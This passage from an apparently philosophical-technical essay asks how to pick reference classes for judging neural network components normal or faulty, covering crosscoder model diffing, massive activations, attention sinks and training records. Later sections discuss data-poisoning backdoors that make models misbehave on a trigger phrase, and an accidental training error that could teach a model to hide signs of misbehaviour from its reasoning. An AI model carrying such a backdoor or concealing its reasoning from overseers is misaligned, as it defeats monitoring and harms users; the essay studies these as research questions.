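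For each model, the researchers took the three most exclusive features, added or subtracted their directions while the model generated text, and looked at the texts that most activated each feature. They found at least one relevant feature for each of the ten models. A method that designates in advance which features are shared succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with a budget of 400 active features. With a budget of 200, the paper reports five successes in one place and four in another.

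*Delta-Crosscoder* also did about as well as a method in which an AI agent examines activation differences and questions the altered model, except on the preference for cats, where the agent did better. The cat result was the weakest of the ten because changing the feature had little consistent effect unless the prompt asked about favourite animals. The researchers knew what they had altered, which makes a relevant feature easier to recognize than it would be in an audit of an unfamiliar model.

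An exclusive feature may reflect a capacity the parent already had. When Kassem and colleagues added the direction for harmful advice to the unaltered parent, it gave harmful advice too. Its later layers could already act on this direction, though the parent did not normally use it. In Hausman's terms, fine-tuning may have changed what the model does more than what it can do. Minder and colleagues likewise say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different text.

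### Parent and siblings as rival classes

Several of the parent models in this study, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were already assistants, so most of the effects of ordinary assistant training were present in both those parents and the altered models. Comparing the altered models with the original base models instead would probably have made the features for refusing requests and answering personal questions stand out as well.

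The following invented example shows how comparing a model with its parent and with its siblings can lead to different conclusions. It gives the contributions of four components on chat data, all measured with the same ablation method.

| Component | Parent | Siblings: mean (standard deviation) | This model | Change from parent | z among siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal feature that all the assistants learned | 0.000 | 0.040 (0.005) | 0.042 | +0.042 | +0.4 |
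| Safety feature that only this model failed to learn | 0.000 | 0.040 (0.005) | 0.000 | 0 | −8.0 |
| Head that this model's fine-tuning damaged | 0.030 | 0.030 (0.004) | 0.010 | −0.020 | −5.0 |
| Head that was already weak in the parent | 0.010 | 0.010 (0.001) | 0.010 | 0 | 0.0 |

The refusal feature is highly anomalous compared with the parent, which has nothing like it, but ordinary among the siblings. An engineer should use the parent to learn what assistant training did, and the siblings to learn whether this assistant turned out like the others. Comparison with the siblings would also reveal the missing safety feature in the second row. Comparison with the parent would miss it, because that comparison detects only changes and nothing changed here.

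A parent is also a single network, so it provides no standard deviation. We can say that a contribution rose by 0.042, but we need other cases to know whether that is a large change. With a crosscoder, we can compare a feature with the rest, since most have a share near 0.5. We then know how much a typical feature changed in this model, but we need the siblings to learn how much this feature usually changes when engineers train an assistant.

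With either class, we still have to choose which ancestors or relatives to include. Llemma descends from CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, so a programming feature in Llemma could be inherited from CodeLlama but new compared with Llama 2. Llama 2's descendants also include the chat assistant Vicuna. Refusing harmful requests might be typical of the chat models in this family but unusual among the coding models, so whether a refusal feature is normal may depend on which relatives we include.

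### Faults that every relative shares

The weak head in the last row of the table looks normal by both standards because it contributes the same amount as it does in the parent and in every sibling. But its counterparts in networks trained from other seeds might contribute five times as much.

Comparison with the parent cannot reveal such a fault, as an experiment by Kassem and colleagues illustrates. To check for false alarms, they applied *Delta-Crosscoder* to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The features that were free to differ all had shares between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method correctly found no difference. It would also have found none if the model had a serious defect, because both copies would have had it.

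Suppose a company fine-tuned ten assistants from the model with the false belief about baking, and the fine-tuning did not correct the belief. The feature behind the belief stood out when the researchers compared the altered model with the original Llama model. But it would have a share of about 0.5 in a comparison between one of the assistants and its parent, the altered model, and it would be typical of the siblings.

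An older checkpoint can reveal the fault if the network worked properly before the fault appeared. If the component never developed properly, no earlier checkpoint will contain a sound version, and we need networks that do not descend from the same parent. For a large model trained only once, those networks will usually have a different training recipe, and often a different architecture.

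## Other architectures and model families

Comparing a family of models with a network that shares no ancestor with them can reveal a fault that the whole family has. But the network will also differ from the family in ordinary ways, as a cat's night vision differs from a person's. To separate the faults from the ordinary differences, we need to know which networks are of the same kind.

### What a species of networks would be

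Sorting networks by layer design, size, developer or training recipe produces different groups. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has the same layer design and size as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, but DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning the base model behind Qwen3-8B. Qwen3.5 also comes from Alibaba, but three out of four of its layers replace ordinary attention with a calculation that needs less compute.

Shared ancestry is a poor guide to which networks are built alike. Networks trained from different seeds resemble one another because they were made with the same recipe, not because they have common ancestors, as animals of one species do. Companies also copy one another's designs. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani et al., 2026) points out that Meta's Llama models strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

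Boorse's own requirement, a uniform functional design, is more useful because it focuses on the differences that change what the parts do. Only experiments can show which differences those are, and the answer may vary from part to part. Massive activations are a good test case because researchers have measured them in many kinds of network.

### How massive activations arise

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers. Most models have massive activations, which are values thousands of times larger than the rest that appear in a few positions in the list and only at a few tokens. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports values of around 3,000, always in the same few positions of a given model.

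Sun and colleagues traced the huge values through several Llama and Qwen models. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, alternating between attention blocks and feed-forward blocks (the ones that contain the neurons). The fourth block adds the huge values, and the 62nd cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. They persist in between because the blocks there only add to the list, and their additions are a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

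The affected token is usually the first one in the text. In seven models, at least 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so later in a text. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the early attention blocks transform it in the same way every time. This pushes it towards a pattern that a feed-forward block then amplifies. Full stops and line breaks can also trigger the effect, because in some early heads these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

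The amplification is strong because this kind of feed-forward block multiplies two versions of its input together. If the triggering pattern becomes ten times as strong, the output becomes about a hundred times as large. To explain the trigger, Sun and colleagues assume that one function inside the block leaves its input almost unchanged, but *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this approximately true in only one of the six models it examined.

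Mao and colleagues trace massive activations to a single position in the block's input. In Llama-3.2-1B, this is position 894. For the first token of a sample text, its value was 8.8, while all other values were below 2 in magnitude. To test whether the position matters, they gave the block random numbers and moved the largest one to position 894. This produced massive activations in the output, but moving the largest number to position 0 or 1,742 did not.

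The six models came from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Each had one such position, but the position varied by model, as did whether a high or a low value triggered the effect. Position therefore can't be used to find counterparts across families, even though the mechanism is much the same.

### The link to attention sinks

An attention head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads then give most of their attention to the first token regardless of its content, which makes that token an attention sink. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7 percent of all attention on average, and 83 percent in one layer.

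Massive activations help heads to recognize a sink. Before each block, most current models rescale a token's list of numbers to a standard overall size:

rescaled list = √(number of entries) × list / length of list

Here "length" means the square root of the sum of the squares. Suppose two tokens have the lists (1000, 1, 2, −1) and (1000, −2, 1, 3). After rescaling, both are almost exactly (2, 0, 0, 0), so the heads receive nearly the same input from each. If the first entry of each were 1 instead of 1,000, the rescaled lists would be about (0.8, 0.8, 1.5, −0.8) and (0.5, −1.0, 0.5, 1.5), which are easy to distinguish. The huge value thus gives the heads a nearly constant target for attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

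The timing fits this account. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations emerge in a single layer and that sinks begin in the next one. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* found a gap between the two of two layers in GPT-2, one in Pythia and none in Llama.

But Sun and colleagues showed that sinks can form without massive activations, and that massive activations can occur with few sinks. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one thing at a time. The table gives some of their results. The sink ratio measures how common sinks are among the heads, and perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, so lower is better.

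| Change to the standard model | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Rescaling each block's output as well as its input | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Replacing the rescaling with a function that limits each number separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Adding a gate to the output of attention | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Training only on predictions late in a text | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
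| Removing the pressure towards small weights | 33.8% | 12,275 | 10.4 |

The two changes to the rescaling reduce massive activations but leave sinks common. Training only on late predictions produces fewer sinks but a massive activation ten times as large. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help with short texts and with predictions that depend on nearby words, because sinks let a head ignore distant tokens. Perplexity barely changes in most rows, so neither sinks nor massive activations are necessary for good performance in every design.

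### Networks with a gate

The gate in the fourth row multiplies the output of attention by numbers between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from the current token. The network can then turn down a head that has nothing useful to contribute, without needing a sink. In the 15-billion-weight model that Rizwan and colleagues cite, gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Next has since adopted this kind of gate.

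The gate shrinks some patterns more than others. Kim and colleagues compared a network's attention output before and after the gate, with the scale of each number standardized. The patterns most closely aligned with sinks kept 74 percent of their variance, while weakly aligned patterns kept 94.5 percent.

The effect of gating on sinks depends on the gate's design. Sun and colleagues found that a gate with the same fixed values for every token left the sink ratio at 41 to 44 percent. The effect may also depend on model size, since gating did not reproduce the published effect in Rizwan and colleagues' own models, which had only about a million weights each.

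We can use Sun and colleagues' results to build two small reference classes. One contains their three models with gates that respond to the text processed so far. The other contains the standard model and five models whose gates are fixed or depend only on a token's position or identity. The table gives the standard scores of two hypothetical networks with largest activations of 1,900 and 200.

| Reference class | Mean | Standard deviation | z for 1,900 | z for 200 |
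|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models with responsive gates | 235 | 71 | +23.5 | −0.5 |
| Six models without them | 2,190 | 801 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Massive activations are anomalous in the first class, and their absence is anomalous in the second. The classes are tiny and each design has only one training run, so the exact scores mean little. The second class's standard deviation is large mainly because the standard model, at 3,818, is far above the other five. Excluding that model would change the score of −2.5 to about −19.

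An activation of 1,900 is extreme compared with other values in the same network, whether or not the network has a gate. An anomaly detector that made only this comparison would flag nearly every ungated language model in wide use.

### Whether the missing values matter

Activations are quantities, like hormone levels, so an unusual one doesn't show that anything works badly. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured what massive activations contribute by deleting them in six hybrid models. These models combine ordinary attention layers with layers of linear attention, which needs less computation and compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. The researchers set the first token's four largest values to zero before each ordinary attention layer, and average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 percent.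 When they deleted four random values instead, in two of the models, accuracy on retrieval tasks stayed close to normal.

Massive activations therefore have a function in these models. A network with a responsive gate can do without them. Their absence would be more worrying in an ungated network, but that network might rescale the numbers in another way. An engineer would have to check whether the network performs worse before calling the absence a defect.

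The typical strength of massive activations may not be the best one. Shi and colleagues weakened the influence of these activations in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without further training, and the model's scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points. For Boorse, typical efficiency is enough for health, so a network that could be improved this way is still normal.

### Which differences make a new species

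Released models usually differ in several ways, which makes it hard to tell which difference matters. Su and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using 52 models that other researchers had trained for comparison. Each model has 24 layers, and models of the same size share their training data and recipe. The models vary in which of five types of linear attention they use and in how many layers use ordinary attention.

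With ordinary attention in one layer out of twelve, the activations of sink tokens peaked immediately before an ordinary attention layer in at least 99.4 percent of cases, whichever type of linear attention the model used. Su and colleagues also trained models with a single ordinary attention layer at different depths, and the peak moved with that layer. So the location of massive activations depends on where the ordinary attention layers are.

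How far activations fall between peaks depends on how frequent the ordinary attention layers are. In the models with 1.3 billion weights, activations between two peaks stayed at 7 to 27 percent of peak level when one layer in twelve used ordinary attention, and at 78 to 93 percent when one layer in three did. A level of 80 percent would therefore be normal at one layer in three but far too high at one in twelve. The level also depends on the type of linear attention, ranging from 27 to 60 percent across the five types when one layer in six used ordinary attention.

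The same organization appeared in 12 public models from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with 1.2 to 397 billion weights. Qwen3.5 has gates on its ordinary attention layers but still shows the peaks. In the models that Su and colleagues trained themselves, gates made the peaks much smaller without removing them, so faint peaks are normal for a gated hybrid.

Size and developer are poor ways to define a reference class for massive activations. These activations appear in the same places relative to ordinary attention in models that differ several hundredfold in size, and a single developer, Alibaba, makes both hybrids and models with ordinary attention in every layer. Layer design predicts well where the activations occur, but judging how large they should be also requires knowing the training recipe. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, removing weight decay tripled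 the largest activation, and doubling the training text halved it.

The strictest definition would put only networks with exactly the same recipe in one species. The members would be as comparable as possible, but most large models would be the only member of their species. A wider species has more members but mixes designs in which the same value means different things. It seems best to use the widest species in which the trait we are judging arises in the same way, even if the species differs between traits.

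### Qwen and Llama

Political features probably depend less on the arrangement of layers. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared two assistants of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for two networks. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first matched activations that covered the same passages. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million of these pairs from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chats.

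Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the dictionary in advance into Qwen-only, Llama-only, and shared features, rather than deciding afterwards which features were exclusive. A Qwen-only feature can't help reconstruct Llama's activations, because the method fixes its contribution to that reconstruction at zero.

This makes exclusive features easier to find but makes the label less informative, because the method could assign features to the exclusive sections even if the two networks were identical. In a test on artificial data with known features, it found more of the truly exclusive ones than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features in the real models did not capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screening.

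Two exclusive features did correspond to clear differences. One, in Qwen, concerned alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives. Qwen normally refused to answer a prompt about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced text resembling propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. The other, in Llama, concerned American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority, but suppressing it had no interpretable effect.

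The researchers also tested exclusivity without using the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature, and strengthened the original and the translation in their respective models. A language model rated the similarity of the resulting texts from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. Both political features scored 5, the maximum. Across 30 prompts per feature, strengthening the feature changed the political content of its own model's answers but had almost no effect on the other model.

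They also checked that the crosscoder could match what the two models share. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, translated it through the shared features, and applied it to Qwen, which then flattered users in a similar way. So if the political features don't translate, it is less likely that the translation method fails in general.

The American exceptionalism result is less reliable than the CCP result, because its feature appeared with only two of the three seeds the researchers tried for the crosscoder, while the CCP feature appeared with all three. Even a perfectly reliable result would concern how a model represents something, so Llama may know as much about the CCP's positions as Qwen does without having a matching direction that controls its answers.

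The comparison doesn't establish that the political features come from the countries where the models were made. Qwen and Llama differ in architecture, pretraining data and post-training (the later training that turns a model into an assistant), and any of these could have produced a feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. To separate the causes, researchers could train each architecture separately on each company's data and give all four networks the same post-training. If the CCP feature appeared only in the two networks trained on Qwen's data, the data would be the likely cause.

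In a second comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and found another CCP feature in the DeepSeek model. But this model and Qwen3-8B share a parent model, so both may have inherited the feature, and they don't count as two independent examples of Chinese models. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they had not known about.

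Comparing two networks also can't show which one is abnormal, because each is equally far from their mean and neither can have a standard score beyond 0.71. American exceptionalism might be typical of assistants trained mostly on American text, and the CCP feature might be typical of assistants that must comply with Chinese rules. Finding out would require examining many more models, and a reference class defined by language or legal requirements might be more suitable than one defined by architecture.

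### Similar signs and different functions

Some features recur in very different architectures. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. Every model they tested had patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, so the representations of 13, 23 and 33, for example, have something in common. The patterns appeared in Transformers (the usual architecture, built on attention), in several alternative architectures, and in word-representation methods that predate current language models. Fu and colleagues compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately.

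But the same pattern was not equally useful in every architecture. Fu and colleagues trained three architectures on identical data and tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its representation. Their results correspond to an accuracy of about 86 percent for the Transformer and 80 percent for a network based on linear attention. Accuracy was at the chance level of 10 percent for an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, even though the LSTM's repeating pattern was stronger than the Transformer's. The frequencies of numbers in the training text show the same pattern, so it can arise without the network learning anything useful about digits.

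Testing what the rest of the network can read from the LSTM's number features would show that they are not a normal counterpart of the Transformer's, a difference that an engineer who looked only for the pattern would miss. Architecture is not the only cause, since the LSTM improved when the researchers added connections that let information skip layers, and the Transformer's result depended on the training data and procedure.

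*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim of recurrence. It compares a Pythia Transformer with Mamba, a state-space model, which compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size summary. It reports that 99.98 percent of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature. A feature counts as aligned if its best match scores above 0.35, where the score is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one fires.

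The highest overlap for any feature was 0.41, so even in the best pair, only one feature fired on most of the tokens where either did. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the range of results and did not compare the overlaps with what chance would produce. Two features that fire independently, each on a share p of tokens, have an expected overlap of about p / (2 − p), which is 0.35 when p is 52 percent. The Pythia dictionary also had almost three times as many features as the Mamba one, which gave each Mamba feature more chances of a good match. The study may be right that the two architectures learn similar concepts, but its alignment figure is not good evidence that they do.

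### From components to roles

Mamba has no ordinary attention heads, so we can't use a Transformer's heads as the standard for what is normal in Mamba. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, had to calculate an approximate equivalent of attention before they could look for important parts. They then disturbed parts related to factual knowledge in Mamba and in a Transformer. Perplexity rose on all nine kinds of fact in Mamba but fell on seven of them in the Transformer. The networks may store facts differently, or the disturbed parts may not have been equivalent.

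Comparisons should be between roles rather than components when the networks have no kind of component in common, or when similar-looking components have different uses. For example, *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) found that Transformers and state-space models retrieve information from earlier in a text using the same two roles. A "gather" head condenses each passage into its last token, and an "aggregate" head compares these tokens and extracts the relevant one.

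*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) illustrates gather and aggregate heads with a list of items and values, such as "scallops:50". The gather head moves each item and its value into the line break that follows. To answer a question about scallops, the aggregate head finds the line break that holds their value. Transformers do this explicitly with attention, while state-space models approximate it.

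These roles can depend on very few heads. In a shortened version of Llama-3.1-8B, Bick and colleagues kept only one head in each of the last two layers, a gather head and an aggregate head. The model scored 66 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that requires matching an answer to its letter. Removing the gather head lowered that score to 24 percent, about chance, but the model's average on tests of knowledge stayed at 39 percent. How important the head appears under ablation would therefore depend on the task.

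State-space models perform these roles less well than Transformers. Their equivalent of attention changes more smoothly from token to token, which makes it harder to pick out one item, and they need more heads to reach similar performance. It is therefore fairer to compare all the heads with a given role as a group. Even then, a state-space model that is normal for its kind may be poor by the standard of Transformers.

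Comparison with another species, here another architecture, is more useful to an engineer than to a doctor, because an engineer can more readily replace a part with one of a different design. When Bick and colleagues replaced a single gather or aggregate head in a trained state-space model with a form of attention, the model's scores improved. In hybrids trained from scratch, the attention layers tend to learn the aggregate role without being designed for it. A state-space model that performs this role with its own heads is not defective, but the comparison shows that those heads are worth replacing.

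Researchers often identify gather and aggregate heads by how far performance falls when they remove each head, which would miss a head that had already failed. Giving every network the same test avoids this problem, as it does for induction heads. The same approach works for sinks and gates if we define their shared role as keeping unneeded heads from affecting the output. We would then measure how much unneeded heads disturb each network's predictions, and a gated network without sinks could pass.

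## Whether facts about training can settle which class is right

Kingma argues that no fact makes one reference class the right one for an organism. This argument might not apply to networks, because they have designers, who often record how they trained them. If "uniform functional design" means a shared training recipe, anyone with the records can check whether two networks belong to the same class.

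### The training recipe as a design

Kingma considers a similar idea for organisms, that Nature intended there to be men and women but did not intend anyone to be blind, so blindness would be an accident rather than part of the design. She sets aside the literal version because she rejects appeals to an intelligent creator, and she suspects that Boorse does too. The literal version makes sense for networks, because engineers choose the training recipe.

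Defining a class by its training recipe also excludes some unwanted classes. Networks with weak induction heads do not form their own class, because the weakness results from training and is not specified in any recipe. The rule doesn't mention faults, so it isn't circular. Boorse's wording provides no comparable way to exclude a class of short-sighted people.

Marin, an open project based at Stanford, publishes its code, data, experiments, settings and training logs along with its models (Kilaru and Hall, 2025, *Stanford's Marin foundation model*). But the records of its 32-billion-weight model make it hard to say what the training recipe was.

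According to Marin, the engineers began with a design like that of Meta's Llama 3. By step 80,000 they could no longer control sudden spikes in the loss, so they added a rescaling step inside attention and continued training with most of what the network had learned. They also changed the batch size twice when their hardware changed, and accidentally switched off a safeguard for a few thousand steps. They ran the last 32,000 steps twice because the first attempt had two faults.

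One fault was that the training data contained questions from GSM8K, a mathematics test that the engineers used to evaluate the model. They had changed their code to leave these questions out, but their computers were still using a copy of the data saved before the change. The network was therefore trained on test questions that the recipe in the code excluded.

If a network's design is whatever its engineers did, the test questions were part of the design. Any network trained from the same saved copy would probably share their effects, so comparing such networks would reveal nothing wrong. If the design is instead what the engineers meant to do, the questions were not part of it, but then we are relying on the engineers' intentions as well as on records of what they did.

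Marin's engineers found the contamination by comparing their model with other developers' models. Their model answered 54.7 percent of the GSM8K questions correctly, about 22 points below the weakest of four other models, which gave it a standard score of −5.3 relative to those four. The contaminated copies lacked some markings that appear in the standard version of the test, and the model did badly when those markings were present.

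After the engineers cleaned the data and repeated the last stage, the model scored 69.1 percent. Its standard score was still −2.6, which is abnormal by a cutoff of two standard deviations. But the other models had different training recipes, and at least one was probably strong in mathematics because of its training data. Comparison with other recipes revealed the fault, but it doesn't show whether the remaining gap comes from another fault or an ordinary difference in recipe.

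### Networks trained on tampered data

Contamination can also be deliberate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models on data containing malicious documents, using three seeds per setting. They found that models of every size they tested learned the planted fault when the data contained enough of these documents.

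We can rebuild Kingma's argument with a similar case. Suppose engineers train 100 networks with the same architecture and settings. Ten learn from text that an attacker has tampered with, and all ten develop a component that makes them misbehave when they read a certain phrase. The other 90 learn from clean text and don't develop it. On a test that includes the phrase, the component contributes −0.05 in each of the ten networks, and we count its contribution as zero in the rest.

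The component in an affected network has a standard score of −3.0 relative to all 100 networks, but it is exactly typical of the other networks trained on the tampered text. The ten affected networks share one recipe, so they have a uniform design in the sense just defined. The full set of 100 does not, because its networks did not all learn from the same text.

The result is even stranger if the goal is low loss on the training text. The component then has a function, because it improves predictions on the planted documents. A network trained on the same documents that did not develop the component would be the defective one.

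A defender of Boorse will want to exclude the tampered recipe from the reference class. Excluding it because it produces faulty networks would be circular, like excluding heavy drinkers from the reference class for livers because their livers are damaged. Training records can't justify the exclusion either, since they show which text each network was trained on but not which text is the proper standard. Nor does it help to appeal to design, because the attacker designed the tampered text.

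If we used the wider class of all 100 networks, whether the component counts as normal would depend on how many networks the attacker had reached. If the attacker had reached 20, the standard score would be −1.99 and the component would narrowly pass as normal. If we instead excluded documents that make up only a tiny share of the training text, we would also exclude rare subjects, such as cardiology.

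In one respect this problem is harder for networks than for people. A biologist can try to separate a person's inherited design from what the person drinks, but a network's training data are both part of its design and its main exposure to the world. A rule that excluded them would leave out most of what makes networks with the same architecture differ.

### What the developer intended

A developer's intentions provide a reason to exclude the tampered text, since the developer did not mean to train on it. This reason is not circular, because we can establish what the developer intended without first deciding whether the resulting networks are faulty.

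Facts about training can also reveal a mistake that affects every model in a class. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on its language model Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8 percent of training episodes, the system that rewards the model could see its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out signs of misbehaviour. The same error affected two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

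If we compared only these three models, any effect they all shared would look normal. Someone who knew the plan could find the error without comparing models. Redwood Research suggests that checking 100 random examples of what the reward system received would probably have been enough. With 8 percent of episodes affected, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 4,000.

However, the plan isn't always clear. Redwood Research attributes a similar exposure in an earlier model, Opus 4, to Anthropic's apparently unclear priorities about whether to avoid it. If a developer hasn't decided whether to allow something, we can't use its intentions to classify that thing as a fault. A departure from the plan also might not make any component unusual. Redwood guesses that these accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

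The second fault in the Marin run shows another limit. The engineers had shuffled their training text by stepping through it at a fixed interval, because this took little computation and required no stored list. Such a method can leave similar texts close together, and late in training the loss shifted as if the data had changed. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that a different shuffling method completely fixed the problem.

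The engineers intended to use the old shuffle, but they trained on test questions by mistake. Judged by their intentions, only the training on test questions departed from the design, yet they replaced both. To explain why the shuffle was also a fault, we have to refer to its purpose, which was to make each batch a fair sample of the data.

Intentions help even less with individual components, because engineers don't decide what each attention head should do. We can use their intentions to fault a component that makes a network misbehave, but not to determine how much an ordinary head should contribute. We could take the standard from networks that engineers trained exactly as planned, but such networks may not exist.

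This approach also gives up much of what made Boorse's theory statistical. It allows a component found in every existing network to be abnormal because nobody intended the data that produced it. What a developer intended is a fact about what a person wanted, and someone has to decide that the developer's wishes count and the attacker's do not. Most people would agree with that decision, but no measurement of the networks supports it.

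### The narrowest class with reliable data

A single event belongs to many classes, and the same outcome has different frequencies in them. Philosophers of probability have therefore looked for a rule that picks a class without reference to anyone's wishes. Hans Reichenbach's rule, quoted in Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* (1971), is to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled".

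In our example, the narrowest class is the ten networks trained on the tampered text. If ten networks are enough for reliable statistics, the planted component is normal under Reichenbach's rule. If we require 50, only the full class of 100 is large enough, and the component is abnormal. The engineers could then make it normal by training 40 more networks on the tampered text, without changing the network we are judging.

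Salmon objects that the rule's two requirements conflict, because narrowing a class usually makes its statistics less reliable. Reichenbach knew this. He thought that, strictly speaking, probability applies only to sequences of events, and that practical considerations often determine which class we use for a single case.

The rule also gives no answer when two narrow classes overlap and neither contains the other. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle about a rodeo. Only 10 of the 1,000 people there paid to get in. Ten of the 1,000 were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he did not pay seems to be 10 percent if we treat him as a Boy Scout, 33 percent as a Canadian, and 99 percent as a member of the whole crowd.

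We can work out from these numbers that Alfred paid. Nine Boy Scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people if none of them were in both groups. Only ten people paid, so one of them must be in both, and Alfred is the only person who is. With slightly different numbers the puzzle would remain, but we can evidently learn more from overlapping classes together than separately. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* defends a related view, that we can often draw a reasonable conclusion even without good data on the overlap.

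### The class that no further division would change

Salmon's own rule specifies when to stop narrowing a class. He writes P(A, B) for the frequency of a trait B in a class A. Another property, C, is relevant if the members of A that have C show a different frequency of B:

P(A and C, B) ≠ P(A, B)

A class is homogeneous for B if no remaining property is relevant to B, not counting properties we could identify only by already knowing which members have B. Salmon tells us to use the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case.

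To predict whether a man called John Smith will be alive in ten years, we should consider his age, sex, occupation and health, because each changes the frequency of survival, but not his eye colour or number plate. In one of Salmon's examples, the class narrows to 42-year-old American male steeplejacks with advanced lung cancer.

This class is good for predicting how long such a man will live but very poor for deciding whether he is healthy, since everyone in it has advanced lung cancer. Salmon did not propose his rule as a test of health, and if it were used as one, it would select the kind of class that Kingma says Boorse has to exclude.

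The same thing happens with the tampered text. The planted component has a frequency of 0.1 among all 100 networks and 1 among those trained on the tampered text, so the text is a relevant property and we have to divide the class. The component is then perfectly typical of the ten affected networks, which form a homogeneous class because Salmon counts any class as homogeneous if all its members have the trait.

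Discovering the cause of a fault can therefore make the fault normal, but it should not. Before anyone discovers the tampering, engineers don't know how to divide the 100 networks, so Salmon would call the class "epistemically homogeneous". The component is rare in that class and looks abnormal. Once the engineers discover which text caused it, they have to use the smaller class of networks trained on that text, in which the component is normal.

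Salmon's rule causes even more trouble because training is nearly deterministic. Salmon allowed a homogeneous class to contain both members that have the trait and members that lack it. His example was radioactive atoms, some of which decay within a given time and some of which don't, although nothing distinguishes them beforehand. But repeating a training run with the same recipe and seed produces nearly the same network, apart from small differences in how the hardware carries out the arithmetic. The seed is then a relevant property for almost any trait that varies between runs, and dividing the class by seed makes nearly every component typical of its class.

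The rule has other problems. Salmon admits that a case can belong to two equally broad homogeneous classes with different frequencies. For example, red balls might appear in a quarter of the prime-numbered draws from an urn and three quarters of the even-numbered draws. The second draw belongs to both classes. Roth and Tolbert add that nobody can check every possible division with finite data. A reply to Salmon, also called *Statistical Explanation*, argues that scientific explanations cannot in general meet his requirement.

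*A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, written for legal disputes, suggests using statistical model selection to choose classes. This would make the rule easier to apply but would probably not help with the planted component. A method that rewards accurate prediction would normally take the tampered text into account, because no other property predicts the component so well.

### Consistency with many classes

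Roth and Tolbert avoid choosing a single class. They start with a model that predicts the probability of some outcome for each case, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within 12 weeks. The model is consistent with a class if its average prediction there is close to the observed frequency:

|average prediction − observed frequency| ≤ ε

Here ε is a small allowed error. A model that meets this condition for every class in a collection is "multicalibrated" for that collection. The classes can overlap, and a method from earlier work can produce such a model for any collection, given enough data on the rarest class.

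Two models could both pass and still disagree about many individuals. Roth and Tolbert call this the reference class problem at scale and show how to resolve it.

1. Suppose the models differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of all cases. Sort these cases into two groups, according to which model gives the higher probability. At least one group contains a share of ε/2 or more.
2. In that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε. At least one of them must therefore be more than ε/2 away from the observed frequency.
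3. Correct that model on that group, which lowers its average squared error.
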